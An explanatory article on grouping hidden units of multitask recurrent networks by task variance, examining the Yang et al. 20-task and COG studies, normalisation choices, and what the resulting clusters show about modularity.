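# Grouping the hidden units of recurrent networks by task involvement, and what the groups show about modularity

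## Recurrent networks trained on many tasks and the claim about their clusters

A recurrent neural network is a computer model made of simple units that exchange numbers over a series of time steps. It is called recurrent because the units' output at one step is part of their input at the next, which lets the network retain information about an input after the input ends. Neuroscientists train these networks on the tasks they give to monkeys and people. They then use the trained network as a rough model of a brain circuit, one in which they can record every unit and silence any of them.

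Most of the early studies trained one network on one task. Yang, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Clustering and compositionality of task representations in a neural network*, trained a single network on 20 tasks and examined which units were involved in which tasks. The units formed clusters, each involved mainly in its own subset of the tasks. This result lies between two extremes, one in which each task has its own set of units and one in which every unit is involved in every task. A revised version of the study appeared in a journal in 2019.

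Other researchers have since applied the same grouping to other networks, and they disagree about what it shows. Clusters are good evidence for modularity in only some senses of the word, even though a cluster looks like a module, a part of the network with its own function.

### The update equation

The units in question are the hidden units, which sit between the units that carry inputs and the units that carry outputs. The network of 2017 had 256 of them, and so did the main network of 2019. At each time step a hidden unit has an activity, which is a single number. The unit receives the activities of the input units and of the hidden units, each multiplied by a connection weight. It adds them up together with a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The result pulls the old activity part of the way toward a new value:

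$$\mathbf{r}_t = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \alpha\, f\left(W_{\text{rec}}\,\mathbf{r}_{t-1} + W_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf{u}_t + \mathbf{b} + \text{noise}\right)$$

Here **r** lists the activities of the hidden units at step *t*, and **u** lists the inputs. *W*<sub>rec</sub> holds the weights between hidden units, *W*<sub>in</sub> the weights from inputs to hidden units, and **b** the biases. The activation function is *f*, and the noise is a fresh random number for each unit at each step. The constant α sets how far an activity moves in one step. With steps of 20 milliseconds and a time constant of 100 milliseconds, α is 0.2. If a hidden unit has an activity of 0.5 and its activation function returns 1.0, the new activity is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6.

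Three activation functions are common in this literature. Softplus, log(1 + e<sup>x</sup>), is always positive and has no upper limit. ReLU turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones as they are. Tanh maps every sum into the range from −1 to +1. The main network of 2019 used softplus.

Training sets the weights and biases, usually through supervised learning. *Artificial Neural Networks for Neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020) describes the procedure. The experimenter supplies inputs with the correct outputs, and an algorithm changes the weights in small steps to shrink the difference between the correct and actual outputs. Nobody assigns hidden units to tasks, so any groups that exist at the end arose from training.

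A single network needs a rule input to perform 20 tasks, because the input indicates which task is current. It has one unit per task. Throughout each trial, the current task's unit is set to 1 and the other 19 are set to 0. The weights are fixed after training, so when two trials present the same stimulus with the same timing, only the rule input can make the correct answers differ.

### Twenty cognitive tasks

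The tasks are simplified versions of experiments that neuroscientists run on animals. Besides the 20 rule units, the network has a fixation input, which means "do not respond yet" while it is on, and two rings of 32 input units. Each ring encodes a direction between 0 and 360 degrees. The two rings represent two modalities, such as the motion of a stimulus and its color. The output consists of one fixation unit and a ring of 32 units that gives the direction of the response.

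| Family | Tasks | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Go, RT Go, Dly Go | Toward the stimulus: when the fixation input ends, at once, or after a delay |
| Anti | Anti, RT Anti, Dly Anti | Opposite to the stimulus, with the same three timings |
| Decision making (DM) | DM 1, DM 2, Ctx DM 1, Ctx DM 2, MultSen DM | Toward the stronger of two simultaneous stimuli |
| Delayed decision making (Dly DM) | Dly DM 1, Dly DM 2, Ctx Dly DM 1, Ctx Dly DM 2, MultSen Dly DM | Toward the stronger of two stimuli with a delay between them |
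| Matching | DMS, DNMS, DMC, DNMC | Toward the later stimulus if it matches the earlier one in direction (DMS) or category (DMC), or if it fails to match (DNMS, DNMC); otherwise no response |

RT stands for reaction time, Dly for delayed, Ctx for context-dependent and MultSen for multi-sensory. The numbers 1 and 2 indicate the relevant modality.

In a Go trial, the fixation input and the Go rule unit are on, and a stimulus appears at, say, 90 degrees in one of the rings. For the next 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, the network should keep its fixation output unit high and its response ring quiet. Then the fixation input drops to zero, and activity in the response ring should peak at 90 degrees. The trial counts as correct if the network holds fixation and then responds within 36 degrees of the target.

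An Anti trial can have the same stimulus and timing. Only the rule unit differs, and the response should now peak at 270 degrees.

In a Ctx DM 1 trial two stimuli appear together, say at 60 and 200 degrees, and each appears in both modalities. In modality 1 the stimulus at 60 degrees has strength 1.04 and the other 0.96. In modality 2 the strengths are 0.92 and 1.08, so the stronger stimulus differs between modalities. The network must ignore modality 2, so the correct response is 60 degrees. Under the Ctx DM 2 rule, the correct response to the same inputs is 200 degrees. The differences are small and the inputs are noisy, so adding up the evidence over time helps. With ordinary training, networks settled on averaging both modalities, which is right on nearly 75% of trials, so the experimenters had to present these two tasks five times as often as the others.

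The tasks overlap by design. Dly Go and Dly DM 1 both require memory, and Dly Anti requires memory plus a reversal of direction. This overlap raises the question of whether a group of hidden units might serve memory in every task that requires it. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, a 2026 paper, reuses both the tasks and the 256-unit design.

### The COG tasks

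A year after the preprint, two of its authors and other colleagues applied the method to a harder problem. *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (Yang, Ganichev and colleagues, 2018) introduced COG, a set of visual reasoning tasks. The network receives an instruction in rough English and a short sequence of images, four in the standard setting, of colored shapes and letters. For each image, it has to produce a word or point to a location.

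In COG, the experimenters defined eight operators and built every task from them. Select picks out the objects with certain attributes and can do so from earlier images, which requires memory. GetColor, GetShape and GetLoc read off an attribute of an object. Exist checks whether a set of objects is non-empty, Equal compares two attributes, And joins two truth values, and Switch chooses between two branches. The instruction "exist now red circle", for instance, is Exist applied to the result of Select. Each task is a graph of 2 to 11 operators. COG has 44 tasks, and filling in the colors, shapes and times yields more than two trillion distinct instances.

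This network processes the instruction with a language network instead of using a row of rule units. A recurrent controller uses the language network's output as it directs attention and memory. The controller is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent layer in which a learned quantity that varies from step to step replaces the fixed α. The best network ran the controller for five steps on each image and reached 93.7% accuracy.

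More strikingly, the networks could also perform tasks they had never trained on. The team trained 44 groups of ten networks, leaving out a different task for each group. Averaged across the best network in each group, accuracy on the missing task was 85.4%, where chance was 26.7%. It is hard to see how a network could do that without reusing pieces it had learned for other tasks, and the team looked for those pieces in the controller.

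### Where the one-operation claim comes from

In the COG paper, Yang and colleagues mention as a possible explanation the "suggestion" that networks perform many tasks by engaging clusters of units, "where each cluster supports one operation". They credit the idea to the 2017 preprint. They then measured how much each controller unit's activity varied in each task, grouped the units by this measure, and found clusters.

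The COG team rightly called these analyses preliminary. Their map sorts units by task, and a single task can contain up to 11 operators. A cluster that takes part in ten tasks could serve any operator the ten have in common, or several at once, and the map cannot show which. It is also unclear what should count as one operation. The team treated four ways of using Select as, in effect, separate operators, which would turn the eight operators into eleven, and they described the simplicity of their operators as "intuitive, but not rigorous".

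In the preprint's discussion, Yang and colleagues wrote more cautiously that each cluster "potentially represents" a sequence of sensory and motor events together with a subset of cognitive processes, which could include more than one process. Their results section is bolder and closer to the COG wording, describing units "dedicated to the shared processes rather than the individual tasks". The Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility*, a plain-language article on the 2019 version, describes the clusters as "often dedicated to specific functions". The one-operation claim is the strongest version of an idea that Yang and colleagues mostly hedged.

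### Four claims under one word

When someone calls a network of this kind modular, they may mean any of four things. In rising order of strength:

1. The task-variance profiles of the hidden units, meaning the lists of how much each unit's activity varies in each task, fall into groups.
2. Removing one group harms some tasks and spares the rest.
3. The groups are separate in the wiring, with dense connections inside each group and sparse ones between groups.
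4. Each group carries out one operation.

Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. For example, a hidden unit's activity can vary a great deal with the stimulus while its outgoing weights are close to zero. A group of such units would stand out clearly in the profiles, but the network would perform just as well without it.

Removing a group can do selective harm because of when the group is active, even if it is strongly connected to the rest of the network. In the 2017 network, for example, the Anti units respond mainly in the three Anti tasks. Silencing them destroyed performance on those tasks and left the others essentially intact, yet these units send strong inhibitory connections to the rest of the hidden layer. They stay silent in the other tasks because the rule input units for those tasks have negative weights onto them.

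The Anti units also show why even a well-separated group might not carry out one operation. Their input and output weights have opposite preferred directions, so they rotate the stimulus direction by 180 degrees. Their inhibitory connections also suppress the ordinary response toward the stimulus. This could count as one operation, "respond the other way", or as two, and the profiles don't determine which. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) looked for a firmer definition in the network's dynamics and proposed recurring patterns of activity as the parts that tasks share.

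### Clustered and compositional networks

The 2019 version of the study distinguishes clustering from compositionality. A network is clustered if its hidden units fall into groups by task. It is compositional if its representation of a task is a sum of parts that also appear in other tasks.

Yang and colleagues tested compositionality by setting the Anti and Dly Go rule units to +1 and the Go unit to −1, a combination that never occurred in training. If Dly Go minus Go means "add a delay", the result should be Dly Anti, and the network did perform Dly Anti well. Several other combinations failed. The 2019 version adds a failure where the arithmetic looks just as sensible, since DMC + DNMS − DNMC did not produce DMS. Similar to the Dly Anti result, one direction in the COG controller's activity space separated tasks about shape from the corresponding tasks about color.

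A network can be clustered, compositional, both, or neither. A randomly connected network that mixes stimuli and rule inputs might solve many tasks while being neither. If every task uses a separate population of units, the network is clustered but not compositional. If each shared process has its own cluster, the network is both.

In the remaining case, a network is compositional but has no clusters. For example, one hidden unit might be active in tasks with a delay and another in tasks with a reversed response. Writing their activities as a pair, Go is (0, 0), Dly Go is (1, 0), Anti is (0, 1) and Dly Anti is (1, 1). Anti + Dly Go − Go gives (1, 1), which matches Dly Anti. If the two units instead carried the sum and the difference of these activities, the four tasks would become (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0), and the same arithmetic would still work. But both units would now be active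 in Dly Go and in Anti, and neither would be specific to the delay or the reversal, so a method that sorts units by task would not separate them.

Trained networks can come close to this. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that "the units are not specialized" and "the computation is not modular" are different claims, and that researchers have often taken the first as proof of the second. They trained networks on 11 of the cognitive tasks. In the networks with tanh units, silencing groups of hidden units failed to separate Anti from DM 1, but silencing suitably chosen directions in the population activity did.

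## Measuring how much a unit takes part in each task

Sorting hidden units by task requires a measure of how much each unit takes part in each task. Most studies use the task variance (TV), which measures how much a unit's activity varies across stimuli within a task. For example, a unit's TV in the Anti task is zero if its activity is the same in every trial, wherever the stimulus appears, and positive if its activity varies with the stimulus's direction.

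The measure works for any task because it requires only the unit's activity on a set of trials, with no prior assumption about what the unit might encode.

### Computing the task variance

For hidden unit *i* and task *A*, the definition is

$$\mathrm{TV}_i(A) = \Big\langle \big[\, r_i(j,t) - \langle r_i(j,t)\rangle_j \,\big]^2 \Big\rangle_{j,t}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>*(*j*,*t*) is the unit's activity at time *t* in stimulus condition *j*, where a condition is one setting of the stimuli, such as a direction of 90 degrees. Angle brackets stand for an average over the variables in the subscript. The inner average is the unit's mean activity at time *t* across all conditions.

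The 2019 version used this procedure:

1. Keep the trained weights fixed and turn on the rule input for task *A*.
2. Set the internal noise of the hidden units to zero.
3. Run the network on many conditions that span the possible stimuli. In the DM tasks, directions ran from 0 to 360 degrees. Coherence, which is half the difference in strength between the two stimuli, ran from almost 0 to 0.2.
4. At each time point, take the variance of the unit's activity across conditions.
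5. Discard the fixation period, which is the part of the trial before any stimulus appears.
6. Average the variances over the remaining time points.

Leaving the internal noise on would make a unit's activity differ between trials even if the stimulus had no effect on it, so every TV would be too high. The 2017 preprint does not mention turning the noise off. The fixation period also has to be excluded, because the inputs are the same in every condition until the stimulus appears. The variance there is close to zero, and including it would lower the average most in the tasks with the longest fixation.

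For 256 units and 20 tasks, the procedure yields 5,120 numbers. The 20 that belong to one unit make up its task-variance profile.

### A unit with four conditions and two time points

Suppose a unit has these activities in the Go task:

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First time point | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Second time point | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

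At the first time point, the activities differ from their mean by −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0. The squares of these differences are 0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0, and their average, the variance, is 0.02. At the second time point, the differences are twice as large, so the variance is four times as large, 0.08. The unit's TV in Go is the average of the two variances, 0.05.

Swapping the table's columns for 0 and 180 degrees leaves the TV at 0.05. Adding 1 to all four activities at the second time point also leaves it unchanged, because the mean rises by 1 too. Doubling every activity raises the TV to 0.2.

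### What the number captures

The swapped columns describe a unit that prefers the opposite direction, and it gets the same TV. This is useful for grouping, because a network needs units with many preferred directions to perform Go, and a measure of involvement should not separate them. But units that differ in more important ways can also have the same TV. One unit might encode the direction of the stimulus and another the strength of the evidence, and their TVs could be identical. A unit might also have the same TV in two tasks but encode something different in each.

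Motor signals also contribute to TV. The correct response depends on the stimulus, so the activity of a unit that encodes only response direction varies across conditions. Such a unit could have the same TV in Go and Anti because responses cover the whole circle in both, even though the two tasks map stimuli to responses in opposite ways. A high TV in many tasks may therefore mean only that the unit helps to drive the output.

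The size of a TV also depends on the scale of the unit's activity, which can be arbitrary. In a noise-free ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it doubles the unit's activity and quadruples its TV in every task. Dividing each profile by its largest entry removes this difference.

### Units that score zero

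The 2019 version acknowledges that a unit has a TV of zero if it signals only the rule or only the time. For example, a unit whose activity is 0.9 throughout every Anti trial and 0 in all other tasks identifies the task perfectly, and might be what suppresses the ordinary response toward the stimulus. But its activity is the same for all stimuli within each task, so all 20 entries of its profile are zero. A unit that ramps up over the trial in the same way for every stimulus also scores zero, for the same reason that adding 1 to a whole row of the table changed nothing.

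Some units might even have the same activity at all times and in all tasks. Such a unit would have a profile of all zeros, but it would still act as an extra bias for the units it connects to. If its activity is 1 and its outgoing weights are 0.5, silencing it lowers the summed input of each of those units by 0.5, which could ruin performance on every task.

The 2019 version discards these units before clustering because their TVs add up to less than 0.001, and the COG paper does the same with a cutoff of 0.01. Silencing the clusters one at a time therefore never tests these units.

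Driscoll and colleagues argue that the measure can be trusted in their own networks because they trained them with a penalty on activity. Any nonzero activity increases the loss, so a unit whose activity varies a lot probably does something useful. This is a fair argument for taking high TVs seriously, but not for dismissing low ones, since constant nonzero activity is also penalized and by the same logic is probably useful too. The argument also depends on the activity penalty, which other networks lacked. The COG network had a penalty only on its weights, and in the 2019 version the main network's loss was the output error alone.

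Another limit is that TVs are computed one unit at a time, so they cannot be used to tell whether two units with equal TVs carry the same signal or unrelated ones. This matters in practice, because in the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues the separation between tasks appeared only in combinations of units.

### The choice of test stimuli

A TV describes a unit together with the set of stimuli that the experimenter chose. The dependence is easiest to see for a linear unit, whose activity is *gs* + *b* for a stimulus value *s*, a gain *g* and a constant *b*. Its variance across conditions is

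$$\mathrm{Var}(gs + b) = g^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$$

Doubling the range of *s* multiplies both Var(*s*) and the TV by four. Suppose the unit has the same gain in tasks A and B, and both tasks use stimulus values of −1 and 1. Its TV is *g*² in each. If the experimenter tests task A with −2 and 2 instead, the TV there becomes 4*g*², and the unit looks specialized for A even though the network hasn't changed. The difference between the two TVs divided by their sum, a common index for comparing two tasks, rises from 0 to 0.6.

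Real hidden units are not linear, and widening the range would affect a unit near the upper limit of tanh less than a linear one. But the ranges in the published work are still partly arbitrary. In training, coherence in the DM tasks never exceeded 0.08, but the test conditions went up to 0.2. Go has no coherence, so there is no obvious way to match its conditions to those of DM 1.

The problem is smaller for direction, because the experimenters can cover the full circle in every task. Direction also changes the inputs far more than coherence does. For a stimulus of strength 1, an input unit's activity ranges from nearly 0 to 0.8 depending on direction, while a coherence of 0.2 changes it by only a fifth. Units that accumulate evidence are most at risk, because they turn a small difference in strength into a large difference in activity. Recomputing the profiles with a different range is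 a simple way to check whether the same groups appear.

The variance also depends on the mix of trial types. A unit might turn on whenever the network responds, whatever the direction. In Go, the network responds in every condition, so if all trials have the same timing, the unit's activity is always 1 in the response period and its variance there is zero. In DMS, the network responds only when the two stimuli match. If half of the conditions are matches, the unit's activity is 1 in half of them and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.25. If only a tenth were matches, the variance would be 0.09. The unit does the same job in both tasks, but its profile would suggest that it belongs to the matching tasks.

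Even the timing of a trial affects a unit's TV, because the average gives longer periods more weight. Suppose a unit has a variance of 0.1 during a half-second stimulus and is silent afterward. Its TV is 0.05 if the delay after the stimulus lasts half a second, but 0.025 if the delay lasts 1.5 seconds.

### Other versions of the measure

Later users have changed what varies between trials and how time enters the calculation:

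| Version | What varies | Treatment of time | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 version | Stimuli | Average over the trial after fixation | One entry per task |
| Yang and colleagues (COG) | Instructions and images | Average over processing steps | One entry per task with at least 90% accuracy |
| Driscoll and colleagues | Stimuli | Separate calculation for each task period | One entry per period of each task |

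#### Instructions and images together

In COG, selecting the current red object and selecting the latest red object are instances of the same task, while selecting the current circle belongs to a different one. For each task, Yang and colleagues ran 256 examples, which differed in both their instructions and their images, and took the variance across all of them. The variance at any one step therefore has two parts:

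$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \big\langle \mathrm{Var}(r \mid \text{instruction}) \big\rangle + \mathrm{Var}\big(\langle r \mid \text{instruction}\rangle\big)$$

The first part is the variation across images under a fixed instruction, averaged over instructions. The second is the variation in the unit's mean activity across instructions. In the 2019 version, the only instruction is the rule input, which stays fixed within a task, so the second part is zero.

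A COG profile can give the same score to a unit that only retains a word of the instruction and a unit that responds to the image. Suppose a task has two possible instructions, one about red objects and one about blue ones, and two possible images. One unit's activity is 0.8 for the red instruction and 0.2 for the blue one, whatever the image. Another unit's activity is 0.8 for the first image and 0.2 for the second, whatever the instruction. Both have a variance of 0.09, so they get the same score.

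The mixture is a particular problem for the idea that each cluster supports one operation. One instance of a task can contain the word "now" where another contains "last" or "latest". "Now" refers only to the current image, while "last" requires memory of an earlier one. A unit that is active only when the network has to remember something would be active in some instances and not in others, and this alone would give it a high TV. So a high entry in a COG profile could reflect the content that a unit carries or just how often the task uses the unit.

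One advantage of mixing the two sources is that units that carry only part of the instruction no longer score zero, although units that signal only which of the 44 tasks is current still do. One could separate the two sources by fixing an instruction, varying the images, and repeating this for many instructions. Fixing the images and varying the instruction is harder, because the COG program builds each image sequence to suit its instruction. An instruction about red circles makes red objects and circles more likely to appear, so even a purely visual unit's activity would vary with the instruction.

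A sample of 256 is adequate for most units. If activities follow roughly a bell curve, the standard error of a variance estimated from 256 examples is about 9% of its value. The error is larger for a unit that responds to rare events. A unit that is on for only one of the 19 colors would be on in 13 or 14 examples, and the standard error would be about 25% of the variance.

The accuracy cutoff probably affects the map more. Leaving out tasks that the network performs badly makes sense, since their profiles would partly describe how units take part in mistakes. But tasks with more operators tended to take longer to learn or to stay at lower accuracy, so the cutoff is likely to remove complex tasks more often than simple ones. The complex tasks are the ones in which units would have to combine many operations.

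#### One number per task period

A unit that stores a direction during a delay and a unit that drives the response afterward can have the same TV in Dly Go. To tell such units apart, Driscoll and colleagues computed the variance separately for each task period, a stretch of the trial with constant inputs. One of their decision-making tasks has five periods after fixation: a first stimulus, a memory period, a second stimulus, another memory period and a response. Each unit therefore gets five variances for this task instead of one. The 2017 preprint had already included a simpler analysis by period as a supplement to the analysis by task.

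They compute the variance by period because, under the update equation, the network follows one fixed set of dynamics while its inputs are constant and a different set when an input changes. When the stimulus disappears, for instance, the network goes from processing it to remembering it. An average over the whole trial mixes these computations. Computing the variance by period also removes most of the effect of trial timing, since a long delay no longer dilutes the variance in the stimulus period.

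Their second change is less clear. They computed the variance "through time rather than averaging across time", yet each unit ends up with a single number per period. If they pooled all the activities in a period, the measure would also count changes over time that are the same for every stimulus. In the worked example, pooling all eight activities gives 0.0525 instead of 0.05. After adding 1 to the second row, it gives 0.3525, most of which comes from the rise over time. A pooled measure would detect the ramping units that the 2019 version misses, but it could not distinguish them from units that respond to the stimulus.

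None of these per-period versions solves the problem of rule signals, because a unit whose activity is constant within a period and across stimuli scores zero for that period, even if the unit is important for selecting the task.

### Noise in recorded neurons

The same formula applies to neurons in an animal that performs two or more tasks. The 2019 version applies it to earlier recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys had to judge either the motion or the color of a stimulus, in tasks much like Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2.

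A neuron's activity differs from trial to trial even when the stimulus is identical, and no one can switch this noise off. Averaging over trials shrinks it without removing it. Suppose there are *K* conditions with *n* trials each, and the noise on a single trial has variance σ². The average activity in each condition then has a noise variance of σ²/*n*, and the expected result is

$$\text{measured TV} = \text{true TV} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

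The added term is always positive, so noise makes a neuron look more involved than it is. A neuron that doesn't respond to the stimulus would still have a positive TV.

The 2019 team found that using all 36 recorded conditions made the estimates too noisy, so they merged them into four, based on the signs of the motion and color evidence. They smoothed each neuron's spikes over time, averaged the resulting firing rates across the trials in each merged condition, and computed the TV during the stimulus period as before.

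For a neuron with 360 trials and a noise variance of 9, noise adds 0.875 to the TV when the trials are split into 36 conditions of 10 each. Merging these into four conditions of 90 trials each reduces that to 0.075. However, merging also puts strong and weak motion in the same direction into one condition, so the TV no longer reflects any real difference in the neuron's response to them.

To estimate the remaining noise, the team randomly shuffled the trials' condition labels and computed the TV again. The shuffled conditions no longer correspond to different stimuli, so their averages should differ almost entirely by chance. If the shuffled TV is close to zero, noise contributes little to the original TV, but if the two values are close, we can learn almost nothing about the stimulus from the original.

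This check matters when comparing tasks, because noise adds a similar amount to both TVs and makes them look more alike. If a neuron's true TVs are 0.3 in one task and 0 in the other, and noise adds 0.1 to each, the measured values are 0.4 and 0.1, so the neuron appears to take part in both tasks when it takes part in only one. In the monkey recordings, most neurons did appear to take part in both tasks. Noise would bias the result in that direction, so the strength of the finding depends on how far the real TVs exceed the shuffled ones.

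## Normalising the profiles and comparing tasks in pairs

A clustering algorithm groups units whose profiles are close together, and with raw task variances, closeness depends mostly on strength. Suppose four hidden units have these variances in three tasks:

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unit 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |

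Units 1 and 2 have the same preferences. Each varies twice as much in A as in B, and not at all in C. But the straight-line distance between their profiles is 0.89, while the distance from unit 2 to unit 4 is 0.49. An algorithm that works on these numbers is more likely to group unit 2 with unit 4, whose preferences are different, than with unit 1.

### Dividing each profile by its maximum

The usual remedy is to divide each unit's profile by its largest entry:

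$$\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}_i(A) = \frac{\mathrm{TV}_i(A)}{\max_{B}\,\mathrm{TV}_i(B)}$$

Each unit has its own maximum, taken over all tasks *B*. Units 1 and 2 both become (1, 0.5, 0), so the distance between them is zero. Unit 4 becomes (1, 0, 0.75), which is 0.90 away from both.

The 2019 version normalizes profiles in this way, and later studies have kept the step. *Decoding the Enigma* (Sikarwar and Zhang, 2023) applied it to a network with 256 hidden units trained on ten tests of working memory. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang, 2026) applied it to networks that learned by trial and error to choose between offers of goods in five tasks.

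Normalization discards each unit's strength. Unit 1's variance is 100 times unit 2's, so its activity swings ten times as widely, yet the two now count equally. How much this matters depends on the type of network. Battista and colleagues used ReLU units, whose scale of activity is largely arbitrary, so a unit's strength is a poor guide to its importance. The scale is less arbitrary for softplus units, because doubling a unit's input doesn't double its output.

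In either case, a cluster of 50 units could contain 40 that barely respond to anything, and the normalized profiles would not show this. Reporting each cluster's total raw variance next to its profile would make the problem visible.

Yang and colleagues describe this step of the COG analysis inconsistently. In the appendix, they write that they normalized "the maximum task variance of any unit to 1", which could mean dividing the whole table by its largest number. In the example that number is 0.8, so unit 2 would become (0.01, 0.005, 0), still far weaker than unit 1. Their formula, however, takes the maximum over tasks separately for each unit. They probably used the formula, since it agrees with the caption of their map of task variances and with the earlier method.

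### Removing near-silent units

A unit with no variance in any task cannot be normalised, because its maximum is zero. A unit with almost no variance is more troublesome, because normalising can make it look like a specialist. If its variances in tasks A, B and C are 0.0000001, 0.0000003 and 0, its normalised profile is (0.33, 1, 0), and it looks like a specialist for task B.

The cutoffs on summed variance (0.001 in the 2019 version and 0.01 in the COG paper) remove such units. The 2019 team's reason is that injected noise mainly drives these units when the network runs normally. The 0.001 cutoff is very low. Spread evenly over 20 tasks, it is a variance of 0.00005 per task, or a standard deviation of about 0.007 in the unit's activity.

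Because the cutoff applies to the sum of a unit's variances, a unit that takes part in all 20 tasks passes with a variance of 0.00005 in each, while a unit that takes part in only one needs 20 times as much variance in that task. The cutoff also makes the result depend again on the arbitrary scale that normalisation was meant to remove. Unit 2's variances sum to 0.012, so it just passes the COG cutoff and then counts as much as unit 1. If its activity were a tenth smaller, the sum would be 0.0097 and the unit would be excluded.

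According to the 2019 version, the results do not depend strongly on the threshold. To check this in another network, one could:

1. Plot a histogram of the summed variances on a logarithmic scale. If there is a wide gap between near-silent and active units, any threshold inside the gap selects the same units.
2. Repeat the clustering with thresholds of, say, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and record how many units remain each time.
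3. Take the units that pass every threshold and check whether the same ones still end up together.
4. Look for clusters that consist mostly of units just above the threshold, since these are the likeliest to disappear.
5. Silence all the discarded units at once. If performance drops, they were not irrelevant, however small their variances.

### How normalization bends a continuum

Every normalized profile has at least one entry equal to 1 and none above it. With two tasks, the profiles therefore lie on two edges of a square. Units that vary more in task A are on the right edge, and units that vary more in task B are on the top edge. Units that vary equally in both are at the corner (1, 1), where the edges meet. With three tasks, the profiles lie on three faces of a cube, one for each possible strongest task, and with 20 tasks, on 20 faces of a 20-dimensional cube.

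With two tasks, normalising each unit's profile by its larger value can turn a smooth continuum into two straight edges that meet at a corner, (1, 1). Near-ties stay close together. For example, raw profiles of (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50) become (1, 0.98) and (0.98, 1). But if the units are spread evenly along both edges and an algorithm such as k-means has to divide them into two groups, it will cut at the corner. The result looks like one group per strongest task, although there is no gap between the groups.

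The effect is stronger when variances span several orders of magnitude. Suppose each unit's variances in A and B are independent, and their base-10 logarithms follow the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1. On logarithmic axes, the units form a single round cloud. After normalization, 48% of them have a smaller entry below 0.1, so they lie near (1, 0) or (0, 1). Only 17% have a smaller entry above 0.5. A map of these normalized profiles would seem to show two kinds of specialists with a few units in between.

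Most units in this example vary much more in one task than in the other, so it is fair to call them specialized. But the map cannot establish that they form two distinct groups. A scatter plot of the raw variances on logarithmic axes would help, because distinct groups should appear there as separate clouds.

### Other ways to scale the profiles

Dividing by the maximum is one choice among several. Here are the same four units under five treatments:

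| Treatment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 0.4, 0) | (0.008, 0.004, 0) | (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0, 0.3) |
| Divide by the unit's maximum | (1, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0.75) |
| Divide by the unit's sum | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.57, 0, 0.43) |
| Add 0.001, then take log<sub>10</sub> | (−0.10, −0.40, −3.00) | (−2.05, −2.30, −3.00) | (−0.10, −0.40, −0.40) | (−0.40, −3.00, −0.52) |
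| Divide each task by its maximum, then each unit by its own | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0.67, 0, 1) |

**No normalisation** lets strong units dominate. This is appropriate for finding where most of the layer's stimulus-driven variance is, but not for sorting units by preference.

**Dividing by the sum** gives the share of a unit's variance that falls in each task. With two tasks, this removes the corner because all profiles lie on a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but units still crowd toward the ends of that line. Sum normalization differs more from maximum normalization in how it treats generalists. With 20 tasks, a unit that varies in only one task and a unit that varies equally in all of them are 4.4 apart under maximum normalization, while two specialists for different tasks are 1.4 apart. Under sum normalization, the two specialists are still 1.4 apart, but the specialist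 and the generalist are 0.97 apart. So maximum normalization tends to separate units by how many tasks they take part in, while sum normalization gives more weight to which tasks those are.

**Logarithms** are useful for comparing variances by their ratio. The step from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as the step from 0.1 to 1, which helps when variances span a wide range. But zero has no logarithm, so we have to add a small constant first, and the choice of constant affects the result. Unit 1's entries for A and C differ by 2.9 with a constant of 0.001 and by 4.9 with a constant of 0.00001.

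**Scaling each task first** suits the question of which units a task engages more than other tasks do, after allowing for how strongly each task drives the whole layer. None of the other treatments makes this allowance. In the example, the largest variance in task A is 0.8, twice the largest in B or C. Dividing within units leaves A as the strongest task for all four units. After scaling each task, unit 4's strongest task is C, and units 1 to 3 no longer favor A over B.

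The right choice depends on why task A produces more variance. If the experimenter tested A with a wider range of stimuli, the extra variance comes from the stimuli rather than the network, and scaling the task removes it. But if A recruits the layer more heavily, scaling hides a real difference. Scaling can also inflate a task that hardly engages any unit, just as dividing within units inflates a near-silent unit. Dividing each task by its standard deviation across units, a common choice in statistics, also shrinks the differences that clustering is supposed to find, because a task that splits the units cleanly into involved and uninvolved has a large standard deviation.

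If the same groups appear under several of these treatments, they are unlikely to be a product of the scaling.

### Fractional task variance

A full profile covers all the tasks at once, which makes it hard to see how any two of them are related. For this purpose the 2019 version introduced the fractional task variance (FTV), which compares a unit's variances in one pair of tasks:

$$\mathrm{FTV}_i(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{TV}_i(A) - \mathrm{TV}_i(B)}{\mathrm{TV}_i(A) + \mathrm{TV}_i(B)}$$

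The result is +1 if the unit varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. For unit 1, FTV(A, B) is (0.8 − 0.4) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.33. The other values are:

| | FTV(A, B) | FTV(A, C) | FTV(B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units 1 and 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Unit 4 | 1 | 0.14 | −1 |

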